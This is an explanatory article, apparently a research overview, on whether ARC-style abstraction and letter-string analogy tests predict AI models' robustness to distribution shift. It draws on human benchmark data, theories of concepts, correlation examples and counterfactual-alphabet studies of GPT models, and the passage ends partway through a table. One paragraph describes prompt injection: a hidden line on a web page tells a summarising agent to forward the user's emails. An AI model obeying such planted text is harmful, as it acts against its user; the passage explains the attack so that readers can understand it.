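# Do abstraction and analogy tests predict how AI models behave under distribution shift?

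## What do abstraction and analogy tests ask, and what is a distribution shift?

Abstraction and analogy tests are puzzles in which a solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Psychologists began giving such puzzles to people in the first half of the twentieth century, and AI researchers now give them to language models. Abstraction here means representing what different cases have in common while ignoring details that do not matter. Analogy means applying a relation found in one case to another that looks different on the surface. Most of the puzzles require both, so the term "abstraction test" covers the analogy puzzles too.

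A distribution shift is a difference between the cases that developers trained or tested an AI model on and the cases it is later used on. Some difference always exists. "Distribution" is the statistical term for which kinds of case occur and how often. Cases that differ systematically from the ones used in training or tuning are out of distribution, or OOD. Many people take a high abstraction score as a sign that a model will perform well on OOD cases, since the puzzle-makers try to make every item new. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, call the ability to apply a concept to quite different problems crucial "to any AI system operating in the real world".

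### Two puzzles worked through

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. Here is a small invented puzzle in the same style. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the black background.

```
Demonstration 1     0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
                    1 0 0 0     ->   1 1 1 1
                    0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0

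Demonstration 2     0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
                    0 0 0 0 0   ->   0 0 0 0 0
                    0 0 2 0 0        0 0 2 2 2

Test input          0 3 0 0 0 0
                    0 0 0 0 0 0 ->   ?
                    0 0 0 4 0 0
```

Several rules fit the first demonstration. One is "fill any row that has a coloured cell in it", but it fails on the second demonstration, where the two cells to the left of the 2 stay black. The rule "add two more cells on the right" fits the second demonstration but not the first, where three cells appeared. The simplest rule that fits both is "draw a line from the coloured cell rightwards to the edge". The test input has a wider grid, two new colours and two coloured cells instead of one, but the same rule applies. The top row becomes 0 3 3 3 3 3 and the bottom row 0 0 0 4 4 4. A grid with a single wrong cell scores zero, as Vahdati, Aioanei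 and colleagues (2026) explain in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of work on the benchmark.

A solver needs very little knowledge for this. Chollet assumed only that a solver knows the world contains objects, can count and compare small quantities, and understands some elementary geometry. Developmental psychologists call this core knowledge.

The other puzzle uses strings of letters, a format the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised as a simplified setting for studying analogy. In the standard example, abc becomes abd, and the solver must say what ijk becomes. Most people answer ijl. According to Hofstadter and Gabora's *Synopsis of the workshop on humor and cognition* (1989), they see the first change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" and do the same to ijk. Someone who saw it as "replace the rightmost letter by d" would answer ijd, and someone who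 saw it as "replace the whole string by abd" would answer abd. All three rules fit the example, but they differ in how abstract they are. The last one copies the result, while the first uses a role (the rightmost letter) and a relation (successor) that also apply to ijk.

If xyz replaces ijk, the obvious rule fails because z has no successor. Some people go round to the start of the alphabet and answer xya, while others fall back on xyd. According to Hofstadter and Gabora, most people find wyz the most satisfying answer once they have seen it, though few think of it on their own. It treats xyz as the mirror image of abc, so the leftmost letter changes and "successor" becomes "predecessor". Hofstadter calls this kind of substitution conceptual slippage. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes a milder example, the string ppqqrrss, in which a pair of letters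 plays the role that a single letter played in abc.

A letter-string puzzle has a preferred answer but no provably correct one, and people's preferences vary even between similar puzzles. In *Neural Logic Analogy Learning*, Fan and Zhang (2022) use a survey in which 68 people applied the abc-to-abd change to various strings. The most popular answer for IJJKKK changed all three Ks, but for MRRJJJ, which has the same pattern of repeats, it changed only the last J, with another answer close behind. Anyone who scores AI models on these puzzles therefore has to decide what counts as correct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the standard of an earlier team, whose members had relied on their own intuitions. An answer marked wrong may therefore come from a solver that found a different rule or from one that found no rule.

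### The main tests, and how people do on them

Raven's Progressive Matrices, from 1938, are the oldest of the tests here. Each item is an array of abstract figures with one missing. The figures change along the rows and columns according to hidden rules (for example, a shape rotates or gains a line), and the person picks the missing figure from a set of options. Psychologists usually report a person's score relative to other people's, so there is no single human percentage to compare a model with. Chollet drew on Raven's test when he designed ARC, but an ARC solver must produce the answer rather than choose it from a list.

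Chollet's original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 tasks, 800 of them public, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. For some years the best-known human figures came from two testers, who scored 97% and 98% on the hidden tasks. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the 800 public tasks to 1,729 online workers and allowed three attempts at each. On average, people solved 76.2% of the 400 training tasks and 64.2% of the 400 public evaluation tasks, which are harder. For 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one person found the answer.

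ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same grid format and harder rules. A task may combine several rules, apply a rule in steps that each depend on the one before, or make the rule depend on another feature of the grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and kept a task for the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it. In the final selection, people succeeded on 75% of attempts counted by task and 66% counted by individual test grid. Self-reported occupation, programming skill and mathematical background showed no clear relation to performance.

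ConceptARC, by Moskvichev and colleagues, uses ARC-style grids to test whether a solver who succeeds with a concept in one form also succeeds with it in others. A solver who gets one counting puzzle right may have found a trick that happened to work on that grid. So the team chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "extend to boundary", and wrote ten tasks for each, with three test inputs per task. In one task on sameness, the solver keeps only objects of the same shape; in another, only lines that point the same way; in a third, the solver compares two halves of a grid and copies both if they match. The puzzles are easy by design. Human accuracy ranged from 83% on "order" to 97% on "clean up", and *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives the overall figure as 91%.

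ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead of static puzzles. It has 135 small games, played on a 64-by-64 grid with a few keys and a click. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. For each level that an AI system completes, the scorer divides a typical capable human's number of actions by the system's number and squares the result, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If the human needed 10 actions and the system 100, the system earns (10/100)², or 1%, for that level.

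ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game beat it. Individual players did less well than that figure suggests. On the 25 public games, which are the easy ones, the page's counts add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players beat one of the games, but only two of fourteen beat another. Vahdati and colleagues also list human performance as 100% for all three ARC versions in their comparison table, though their text reports lower averages too. The 100% means that somebody can solve each puzzle, not that an average person solves them all, so a model that reaches 70% on ARC-AGI-1 does not necessarily do worse than an average person.

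### Four kinds of distribution shift

The surface of a problem can change while its underlying structure stays the same. *Response* (2023), a reply to an early study of analogy in language models, poses letter-string problems in a made-up alphabet. A solver who understands "successor" only needs to look up the new order of the letters.

The mix of tasks can change too. The worker who moves from ARC's training tasks to its evaluation tasks sees the same kind of grid and instructions, but the puzzles are different and on average harder. Similarly, a customer-service model gets a different mix of questions when its company starts selling a new product and half the questions are about that product.

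Information can also be faulty or missing. Chollet and colleagues found that a few of their ARC-AGI-2 demonstration grids accidentally contained wrong cells. The human testers ignored those cells and solved the puzzles anyway. A solver that required a rule to fit every cell would have searched for one that did not exist.

Deliberate manipulation differs from all of these because someone chooses the new conditions to make the model fail. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise a web page, and the page's owner has hidden a line in it telling the agent to forward the user's emails. This is called prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. An attacker can try a thousand wordings and keep the one that works, so a model that handles typical odd inputs well may still fail on that one.

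An unseen ARC puzzle has a new rule, but the grid, the colours, the handful of demonstrations and the promise that a tidy rule exists are all familiar. The demonstrations are also nearly always correct and not meant to mislead. Success on these puzzles is therefore direct evidence that a model can handle new rules in a known format. Predicting how it would handle the wrong cell or the hidden instruction requires separate evidence.

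Even the rule can be more or less new. Developers commonly split examples at random into a training part and a test part. Moskvichev and colleagues point out that this does not systematically test out-of-distribution generalisation, because a shortcut that works on one part will tend to work on the other. The ARC-AGI-3 team tried to measure novelty directly. They checked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games probably had too much in common. They also built the private games, which are used for scoring, to be out of distribution relative to the public ones. However, every game still uses the same grid and the same few actions.

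### From a test score to a forecast

Robustness is how little performance falls when inputs or conditions change while the task stays solvable. The usual way to express the fall is relative degradation, the share of its original score that a model loses:

relative degradation = 100 × (clean score − changed score) / clean score

In the human data from LeGris and colleagues, the average score after three attempts was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks, a loss of 12.0 points and a relative degradation of 15.7%. Counting only first attempts, the average fell from 59.9% to 47.8%. That loss is almost the same, at 12.1 points, but the relative degradation is 20.2% because the starting score was lower. Largely different people did the two sets, so these figures compare groups, not the same individuals. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. A model that drops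 from 90% to 72% has a relative degradation of 20%, and one that drops from 50% to 45% has a relative degradation of 10%. The second is more robust by this measure, but most users would still prefer the first because its score after the drop is higher.

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance on something other than the test. A school entrance exam has it if the pupils who do well on the exam go on to get better grades. Researchers usually look for it with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. Take five invented models, with scores in per cent:

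| Model | General capability | Abstraction score | Score under shift | Abstraction minus capability | Shift minus capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 34 | 24 | +4 | −6 |
| B | 40 | 38 | 52 | −2 | +12 |
| C | 50 | 46 | 50 | −4 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 58 | 48 | −2 | −12 |
| E | 70 | 74 | 76 | +4 | +6 |

The first comparison is between the abstraction score and the score under shift. Pearson's correlation uses the size of the differences. It multiplies each model's distance from the average on one score by its distance from the average on the other (the average is 50 on both). For model A, that is −16 × −26, or 416. The five products add up to 1,000. Dividing that by the square root of 1,056 × 1,360, where those two numbers are the sums of the squared distances, removes the units and gives 0.83, a strong correlation.

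Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the models' scores. From worst to best, the models rank A, B, C, D, E on abstraction and A, D, C, B, E under shift, which gives a correlation of 0.60. This is lower than the Pearson correlation because B and D have traded places, and ranks do not reflect that only four points separate them under shift. Neither correlation is the single correct measure, and with five models neither is strong evidence. A Pearson correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to pass the conventional test for statistical significance.

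A test is also less useful for prediction when systems' scores barely differ. In May 2025, the leading systems listed by Chollet and colleagues scored from 17% to 56% on ARC-AGI-1, but all scored 3% or less on ARC-AGI-2, a range that the benchmark's makers generally treat as noise. The same problem arises when scores are near the maximum, which may be starting to happen on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in one configuration, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

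The more serious difficulty is confounding, where a third factor pushes both scores up. Larger models with more and better training tend to do better at nearly everything, so nearly any two tests will correlate across a range of models. The table's second column stands for this general capability. In these invented data the best straight-line forecast of either score from capability is simply the capability figure itself, and the last two columns show how far each model lands above or below it. Model B does much better under shift than its capability suggests (+12) and slightly worse on abstraction (−2). Model E beats the forecast on both. Multiply the two leftovers for each model and the products are −24, −24, 0, +24 and +24, which sum to zero. Once capability has done its work, the abstraction score carries no further information about the score under shift, in spite of the 0.83. (The correlation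 between leftovers of this kind is a partial correlation.)

Someone who knew nothing else about the five models could still use the abstraction score to make a decent guess at which would cope best. But someone who already had the capability figures would learn nothing from it, and developers and buyers of AI systems usually have such figures. So the question is whether a model's abstraction score predicts how it will behave under a given kind of distribution shift, and whether it adds anything to the prediction that general capability already gives.

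## Why would a grasp of abstract concepts be expected to help in new conditions?

A child who has found a coin in a purse and a letter in an envelope can look for biscuits in an unfamiliar tin, because the concept "inside" covers all three. Psychologists agree that concepts let people do this, but they have several theories of what a concept is, which differ on which new cases a concept will cover and where it will start to fail.

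Suppose a solver has learned "inside" only from pictures of a red dot within a blue square outline. It then sees two new pictures, one of a green dot within a winding yellow outline and one of a red dot just beside a blue square. Only the green dot is inside anything, but the picture with the red dot looks much more like the ones the solver learned from.

### Similarity to known cases

According to prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, people store a summary of a category's most common properties and compare new things with it. A robin fits the summary for "bird" much better than a penguin does. According to exemplar theory, people store the individual cases they have encountered and compare new things with those. Under both theories, generalisation depends on resemblance, so performance should decline gradually as cases become less familiar.

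Medin and Schaffer's 1978 exemplar model makes this precise. It compares two things feature by feature, scores 1 for a match and some lower number for a mismatch, and multiplies the scores. Each picture here can be described by four features: the dot's colour, the outline's colour, the outline's shape, and whether the dot is inside the outline. The green dot in the winding outline differs from the known pictures on three features, so if every mismatch scores 0.3, its similarity to them is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. The red dot beside the square differs on one, so its similarity is 0.3. The model therefore rates the wrong picture as about eleven times as similar.

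The error disappears if the solver learns to ignore colour and outline shape. Those mismatches then score 1, and the green dot scores 1 to the red dot's 0.3. But every picture in its training had the same colours and the same square, so training would not teach it to ignore them. The calculation also assumed that the list of features already included "lies within the outline", which is the concept the solver was supposed to learn. A similarity theory can explain abstraction only when combined with an account of which features count.

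### Explanations and relations

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made this complaint in 1985 and proposed that people's explanations of the world determine which features count. In their best-known example, a party guest jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, and the other guests conclude that he is drunk. Few people store "jumps into pools" as a feature of drunk people, but drunkenness would explain what he did. Psychologists call this view the theory-theory, because it likens concepts to parts of a scientific theory. It lets people revise their concepts deliberately. By contrast, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes concepts in prototype theory as mostly adjusting passively to new information.

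On this account, someone who understands "inside" knows that a container's walls block the way out. They can predict that a marble will travel with the cup when someone carries it and fall out when someone turns the cup over, without having seen either happen. The colour of the cup plays no part in the explanation, so changing it should not make the predictions worse. A hole in the cup matters only if the marble fits through it. But this understanding helps only where the explanation applies. An outline on an ARC grid doesn't hold anything in, so knowing about cups helps little in deciding whether a square with one missing cell still has an inside.

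Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory is more exact about what a person carries from a familiar case to a new one. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, separates attributes, which describe a single object, from relations, which connect two or more. That the sun is yellow is an attribute, and that a planet revolves around the sun is a relation. There are also higher-order relations, such as "causes", which connect one relation to another. To understand an analogy, a person pairs the objects of the familiar case (b) with those of the new one (t) and then treats each kind of knowledge differently:

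```
Attribute               A(b1)                         dropped
Relation                R(b1, b2)                 ->  R(t1, t2)
Higher-order relation   R'(R1(b1,b2), R2(b3,b4))  ->  R'(R1(t1,t2), R2(t3,t4))
```

People carry over only some relations when they draw an analogy. If told that an atom is like the solar system, they infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, but not that it is hotter. The sun's greater mass belongs to a connected system that includes its attraction and the planets' orbits, but its temperature does not. Gentner calls this preference for connected systems the systematicity principle.

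One of Gentner's examples uses "inside". Someone hears that heat is like water and knows two things about a vessel of water: the vessel has a lid on top, and puncturing it causes the water to flow out. Both facts include the relation CONTAIN(vessel, water), but only the second includes a cause, so the listener should prefer it when drawing the analogy. Replacing water with heat and the vessel with a house gives the useful inference that heat will escape through a hole in the house. The same mapping can also mislead, because heat passes through unbroken walls, unlike water in an intact vessel. Gentner allows for this, since the rules only produce candidate inferences and the person must judge separately whether they are plausible.

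Some evidence supports the emphasis on relations. Gentner describes studies in which people wrote explanations of comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", and other people sorted the statements into attributes and relations. The explanations contained more relations than attributes, but the same writers' descriptions of the objects did not. The writers also gave the highest ratings to the analogies they had explained with the most relations.

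Structure-mapping and the simple similarity calculation give opposite predictions for the two pictures. If the solver represents the known pictures as CONTAIN(outline, dot), new colours and shapes don't reduce its accuracy, and it correctly rejects the red dot beside the square. However, the theory takes that representation as given. If the solver encoded the pictures as "red near blue", it would map that relation just as well and get both pictures wrong.

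### Concepts that adapt to the situation

Hofstadter and his colleagues objected to this starting point, arguing that people work out how to represent a situation while they search for the analogy, and that the two processes can't be separated. Copycat, a program that Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell began developing in the 1980s, solves letter-string puzzles this way. Hofstadter and Mitchell's *The Copycat Project* illustrates the approach with a puzzle in which aabc becomes aabd and the solver must change ijkk in the same way.

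The literal answer is ijkl, which most people find crude because it breaks up the pair of ks. Many prefer ijll, which applies the change to a group of letters instead of a single letter. People who also want to account for the double a tend to choose hjkk. They match aa, at the left of one string, with kk, at the right of the other. They then treat ijkk as a mirror image, as people who answer wyz do with xyz, and so change the i to h.

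Copycat has a network of roughly 60 concepts, with links whose lengths represent how easily one concept can replace another. Each concept has a fixed core and a halo of concepts it could turn into, and the halo changes with the situation. When the program pairs aa with kk, it must match "leftmost" with "rightmost", which activates the concept "opposite". That shortens every link between opposites, including the one from "successor" to "predecessor", which makes that substitution more likely too. This flexibility only helps when something in the situation justifies it. In the plain puzzle with ijk, nothing suggests pairing a with k, and the same substitutions would produce hjk, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call "downright bizarre".

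Copycat's programmers also gave each concept a depth, which reflects how far it is from anything directly visible. For example, "opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deeper concepts stay active for longer, and Copycat is less likely to replace them. Gentner always ranks relations as more abstract than attributes, but Copycat treats the attribute of being first in the alphabet as deeper than the relation "successor" because the attribute is harder to see.

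This account covers cases where a fixed definition of "inside" fails. The string xax has no enclosed area, but "inside" could become "between". An outline with a missing cell might count as closed if its interior functions as a separate region in the rest of the puzzle. The drawback is that answers vary from run to run. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988) report in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* that Copycat, given that abc becomes abd and asked to change ssrrqqpp in the same way, often answered ssrrqqoo, often ttrrqqpp, and rarely the rigid ssrrqqpd. They meant the alphabet to represent the wider world, and "successor" to represent relations such as "neighbour of". But they supplied all the concepts by hand, and the program starts every run in the same state, so its results don't show how a solver would acquire such concepts or whether the method would work with many thousands of them.

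### Concepts present from infancy

Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge is about where the earliest concepts come from. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue that humans start with four separate systems for objects, agents and their goals, number, and the layout of places, and possibly a fifth for social partners. The object system rests on three principles: objects hold together, move along unbroken paths, and affect each other only by contact. Versions of these systems also appear in other animals and in adults from very different cultures.

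Infants seem to have an early form of the concept "inside". According to research cited in *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, they treat an object going into a container as a different kind of event from an object going behind a screen, even though it disappears from view both times. The paper also cites evidence that adults' performance on simple visual detection tasks reflects the same distinction. *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect "core" mechanics* argues that containment attracts more attention than being hidden behind something because only containment is a mechanical relationship.

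Spelke (2000) emphasises that core knowledge is abstract yet limited to its own domain. The number system works on objects, sounds and actions, but only approximately. Six-month-olds can tell two sets apart only if one is about twice as large as the other, and adults who can't count the items need a difference of roughly 15% to 30%. The object system can follow about three things at once and doesn't cover sand or liquids, so an infant who understands that a ball is inside a cup wouldn't necessarily understand that milk is inside one. Young children who are disoriented in a room use the shape of its walls to find their way again, but they don't use the arrangement of objects in it, although both are geometric.

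Core knowledge can be harmful outside its domain. Objects at the smallest scales physicists study are not cohesive and do not follow continuous paths, and Spelke and Kinzler point out that people make mistakes when they assume otherwise. An abstract concept may thus stay intact when conditions change and yet cause errors.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet used core knowledge to decide what an ARC solver should need to know in advance. The reason lies in his definition of intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines it as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given what a system starts with, what it experiences, and how hard the generalisation is. Each of these terms has a specific meaning:

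- Skill is how well the system ends up doing a task. Chollet treats it as a product of intelligence, not as intelligence itself.
- Scope is the range of tasks under consideration. A system can be intelligent over one range and not over another.
- Priors are whatever useful information the system has before it starts on the task, including anything its designers built in.
- Experience is the useful information it receives while learning the task.
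- Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave open.

Leaving out some weights and averages, the contribution of one task to the measure is:

contribution = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet expresses all three quantities through the lengths of computer programs. Generalisation difficulty is how much information must be added to the shortest program that handles the training examples so that it also solves the test cases, divided by the length of the full solution. It ranges from 0, when the training program already solves the test cases, to 1, when that program is no help at all. Chollet also measures priors and experience relative to the length of the solution.

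Suppose two systems reach the same score on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.1 and the second needs 1.0. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5 for the second. The first is therefore four times as intelligent on this measure, although the two are equally skilled. Without the division, a developer could raise the result by adding practice. Chollet's main argument for the definition is that unlimited priors or experience can produce high skill in a system that barely generalises.

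No general method exists for finding the shortest program for a task, so ARC can only approximate the definition. It gives every solver the same few demonstrations and relies on core knowledge. But the ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, with no adjustment for how much a solver practiced beforehand, so two models with the same score may differ greatly in efficiency.

One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Defining intelligence as efficient learning also leaves out part of what robustness to distribution shift requires. An efficient learner should recover quickly once it has some examples of the new conditions, but a robust system keeps working before it has any, and to do that it may first have to notice that something it already knows applies.

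### People often miss an analogy they could use

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this problem of noticing in people in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They used a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up only where they meet.

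Before they saw the puzzle, some participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode if a large force passes over them, so he divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time. The story and the medical problem involve different objects, but the relations among those objects correspond closely.

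| What participants received | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story, with a hint to use it | 76% of 47 |
| Story with the same solution to a different problem, with a hint | 49% of 45 |
| Fortress story memorised among two others, with a hint | 92% of 12 |
| Fortress story memorised among two others, no hint | 20% of 15 |

In the story used for the third row, the general divides his army to put on an impressive parade. The solution reads almost the same, but he isn't trying to overpower anything. The lower success rate suggests that people used the match between the problems as well as the match between the solutions, much as structure-mapping would predict.

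The last two rows show the effect of the hint. Both groups had memorised the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. The hint said that one of the stories might help, but not which one or how. Without the hint, three of the fifteen people found the solution, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of those had used the story. Twelve said they hadn't thought of using any of the stories.

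These groups were very small. In another experiment, with 37 people and no distracting stories, 43% found the solution before the hint and 76% had by the end. Pedone and colleagues (2001) give similar figures in their summary of the 1980 experiments and a second series from 1983. About 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% with a story, and roughly another 50% once they get a hint. Bauernschmidt also replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

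Gentner had offered a reason for such failures in 1983. People can recall a similar case through its objects or its relations, but a distant analogy shares only relations, so it is harder to recall. Once found, it is more informative because it shares fewer irrelevant details. Later work supported the idea that surface features guide recall, although *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) notes that other researchers have disputed these conclusions. Comparing cases can help. In the 1983 experiments, participants who read two analogous stories and described their similarities well were more likely to solve the tumour problem, according to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989).

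An analogy can also narrow a person's thinking. In the experiment behind the first three rows of the table, 28% of the people without a story proposed protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those with the fortress story. If the weak rays had failed, the people who had found the analogy would have had fewer alternatives to try.

These results limit what anyone can infer from an abstraction test. An ARC solver sees the demonstrations next to the test grid, with instructions to use them, which resembles the condition with the hint. In everyday use, an AI model may have encountered a relevant case long ago, in different words, and often nobody tells it that the case matters. People's success rates in the two conditions of the memory experiment differed by more than 70 percentage points, so a high score with the hint doesn't guarantee a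 high score without it.

### What reasoning tests predict about people

Despite these lapses, people who do well on reasoning tests also tend to do better on other tasks. Psychologists use Raven's matrices to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In *A Meta-Analysis on the Relation Between Fluid Intelligence and Reading/Mathematics*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2019) combined 680 studies and found that fluid intelligence had an average correlation of 0.38 with reading and 0.41 with mathematics.

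Estimates of the correlation between test scores and job performance have fallen over time. They come mostly from broader tests of cognitive ability, which combine abstract reasoning with verbal and numerical questions. For two decades the standard estimate was 0.51, from Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reduced it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Employers only see the performance of people they hired, whose test scores may vary less than those of all applicants, and this lowers the measured correlation. Earlier researchers had overcorrected for this, which explains most of the difference between the two estimates. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2024) used only studies from this century and arrived at 0.22 in *A Contemporary Look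 at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*.

A correlation of 0.31 means that test scores account for about 10% of the variation in job performance, and 0.22 means about 5%. Correlations of this size can be useful to an employer who hires thousands of people, but they are little help in predicting how any one of them will perform. The studies also don't isolate distribution shift. Most of them use supervisors' ratings of ordinary work, so they don't show whether high scorers' performance drops less when the work suddenly changes.

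### Why the same correlation may not hold among models

Even a strong correlation among people wouldn't establish that the same correlation holds for AI models. People who take Raven's test have similar brains and similar early experience, and most have spent no more than a few hours on such puzzles. Differences in their scores therefore partly reflect abilities that they also use in school and at work. In Chollet's terms, people's priors and experience vary little enough that skill is a rough guide to intelligence.

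Models vary enormously in how much they have trained on a type of test and how narrowly they were designed for it. A developer can generate hundreds of thousands of grid puzzles and train a model on them, or build a system around the format of one test. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could do nothing except play chess, although people used to regard strong chess as a sign of a strong general intellect. A model may likewise answer puzzles correctly without using the concepts the puzzle-maker had in mind, and we can't tell from the score alone.

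The correlation could also be higher among models than among people if general capability drives both scores. Many models are variants of the same few base models, so they aren't independent of one another in the way that job applicants are, and a sample of thirty may contain far fewer than thirty separate data points.

Suppose that, among models not trained on puzzles, scoring 10 points higher on an abstraction test goes with scoring 5 points higher under some distribution shift. A developer then trains one of these models on grid puzzles until its abstraction score rises from 40 to 80. Based on the earlier relationship, we would expect its score under the shift to rise by 20 points, but if the training taught the model only how grid puzzles work, that score would not rise at all.

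## Do models still solve analogies when the surface changes?

Changing how a puzzle looks while keeping its rule can show whether a model has learned the rule or only what puzzles with that rule usually look like. For example, a puzzle might use an alphabet of five letters in the order b g c a d. The solver is told that b g c becomes b g a and must work out what g c a becomes. In this alphabet a comes straight after c, so the example replaces the last letter with its successor. The successor of a is d, so the answer is g c d. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet instead will answer g c b, and one who copies the literal change ("make the last letter an a") will leave g c a as it is.

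Researchers call puzzles like this counterfactual tasks, meaning familiar problems moved into a setting that a model's training data probably doesn't contain. These tasks became the main evidence in a long dispute about whether language models can reason by analogy.

### The claim about GPT-3

The dispute began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with university students. GPT-3 worked zero-shot, meaning it had no training on the tasks. One task was a text version of Raven's matrices that used digits instead of figures. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the missing digit is 6. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students, even though it couldn't have seen this format before because the researchers had invented it.

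The letter-string problems used six kinds of change: adding the next letter, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first with its predecessor, removing a repeated letter, correcting a letter that breaks the sequence, and sorting. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of the 57 students. On a problem that half the students got right, GPT-3 would have about a 64% chance of being right. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same types of problem (a correlation of 0.70). Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), a replication with the same title as the original, confirmed the digit-matrix effects with the freely downloadable Mixtral-8x7B, so the result wasn't limited to one company's model.

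### Shuffled alphabets

Damian Hodel and Jevin West pointed out that many websites discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3 might have been trained on them. In their *Response*, they shuffled the alphabet (it began x y l k w b f) and made the puzzles step two letters at a time instead of one. They tested GPT-3 and 121 students. The students' accuracy stayed high, but GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six kinds of problem. The exceptions were removing a repeated letter and sorting, where the answer uses letters already in the string.

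This comparison changed the alphabet and the step together, and used only one shuffled alphabet. In a side check that changed only the alphabet, GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every kind of problem except predecessor, so its accuracy on those other kinds could still have fallen by as much as 70%. GPT-3 clearly depended on something about the familiar problems, but the experiment can't show that it had memorised them.

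Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell varied the alphabets more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places, making seven alphabets for each number, and also created alphabets of non-letter symbols. They gave the problems to 263 people online and to three OpenAI models. In the harder problems, the new string differed from the example in up to three further ways, such as doubled letters or reversed order. The table shows the percentage correct, averaged over all the alphabets.

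| Further differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse on the altered ones and worst of all on symbols. The harder problems are less informative. People did badly on those even with the ordinary alphabet, and their accuracy also fell substantially when a symbol alphabet came with one further difference. (GPT-3's 33.3% leaves out the symbol alphabets, so it isn't quite comparable with the 35.8% for people.)

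### Matrices and stories

Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices in two ways, either letting the blank appear anywhere instead of always at the bottom right, or replacing the digits with symbols. They tested 301 people on these altered matrices.

They also used 18 story problems that Gentner and colleagues had written for people. In one, a mule thinks some pears look rotten, wants to check, can't reach them and is disappointed. The matching story is about a girl who suspects that some records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, and can't afford them. In the decoy, the same girl wants the records, can't afford them and then decides that they're probably boring. Both stories share the girl and the records, but only the matching one has the same causes and effects as the mule's story. Lewis and Mitchell varied which of the two came first. They also noticed that the matching story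 often followed the original sentence by sentence, which could give the answer away, so they paraphrased it. The human sample was 245 people. Again, the figures are percentages correct:

| Test | Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | Standard | 71.5 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Digit matrices | Blank moved | 77.1 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Digit matrices | Symbols | 70.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
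| Stories | Match comes first | 78 | not tested | 100 |
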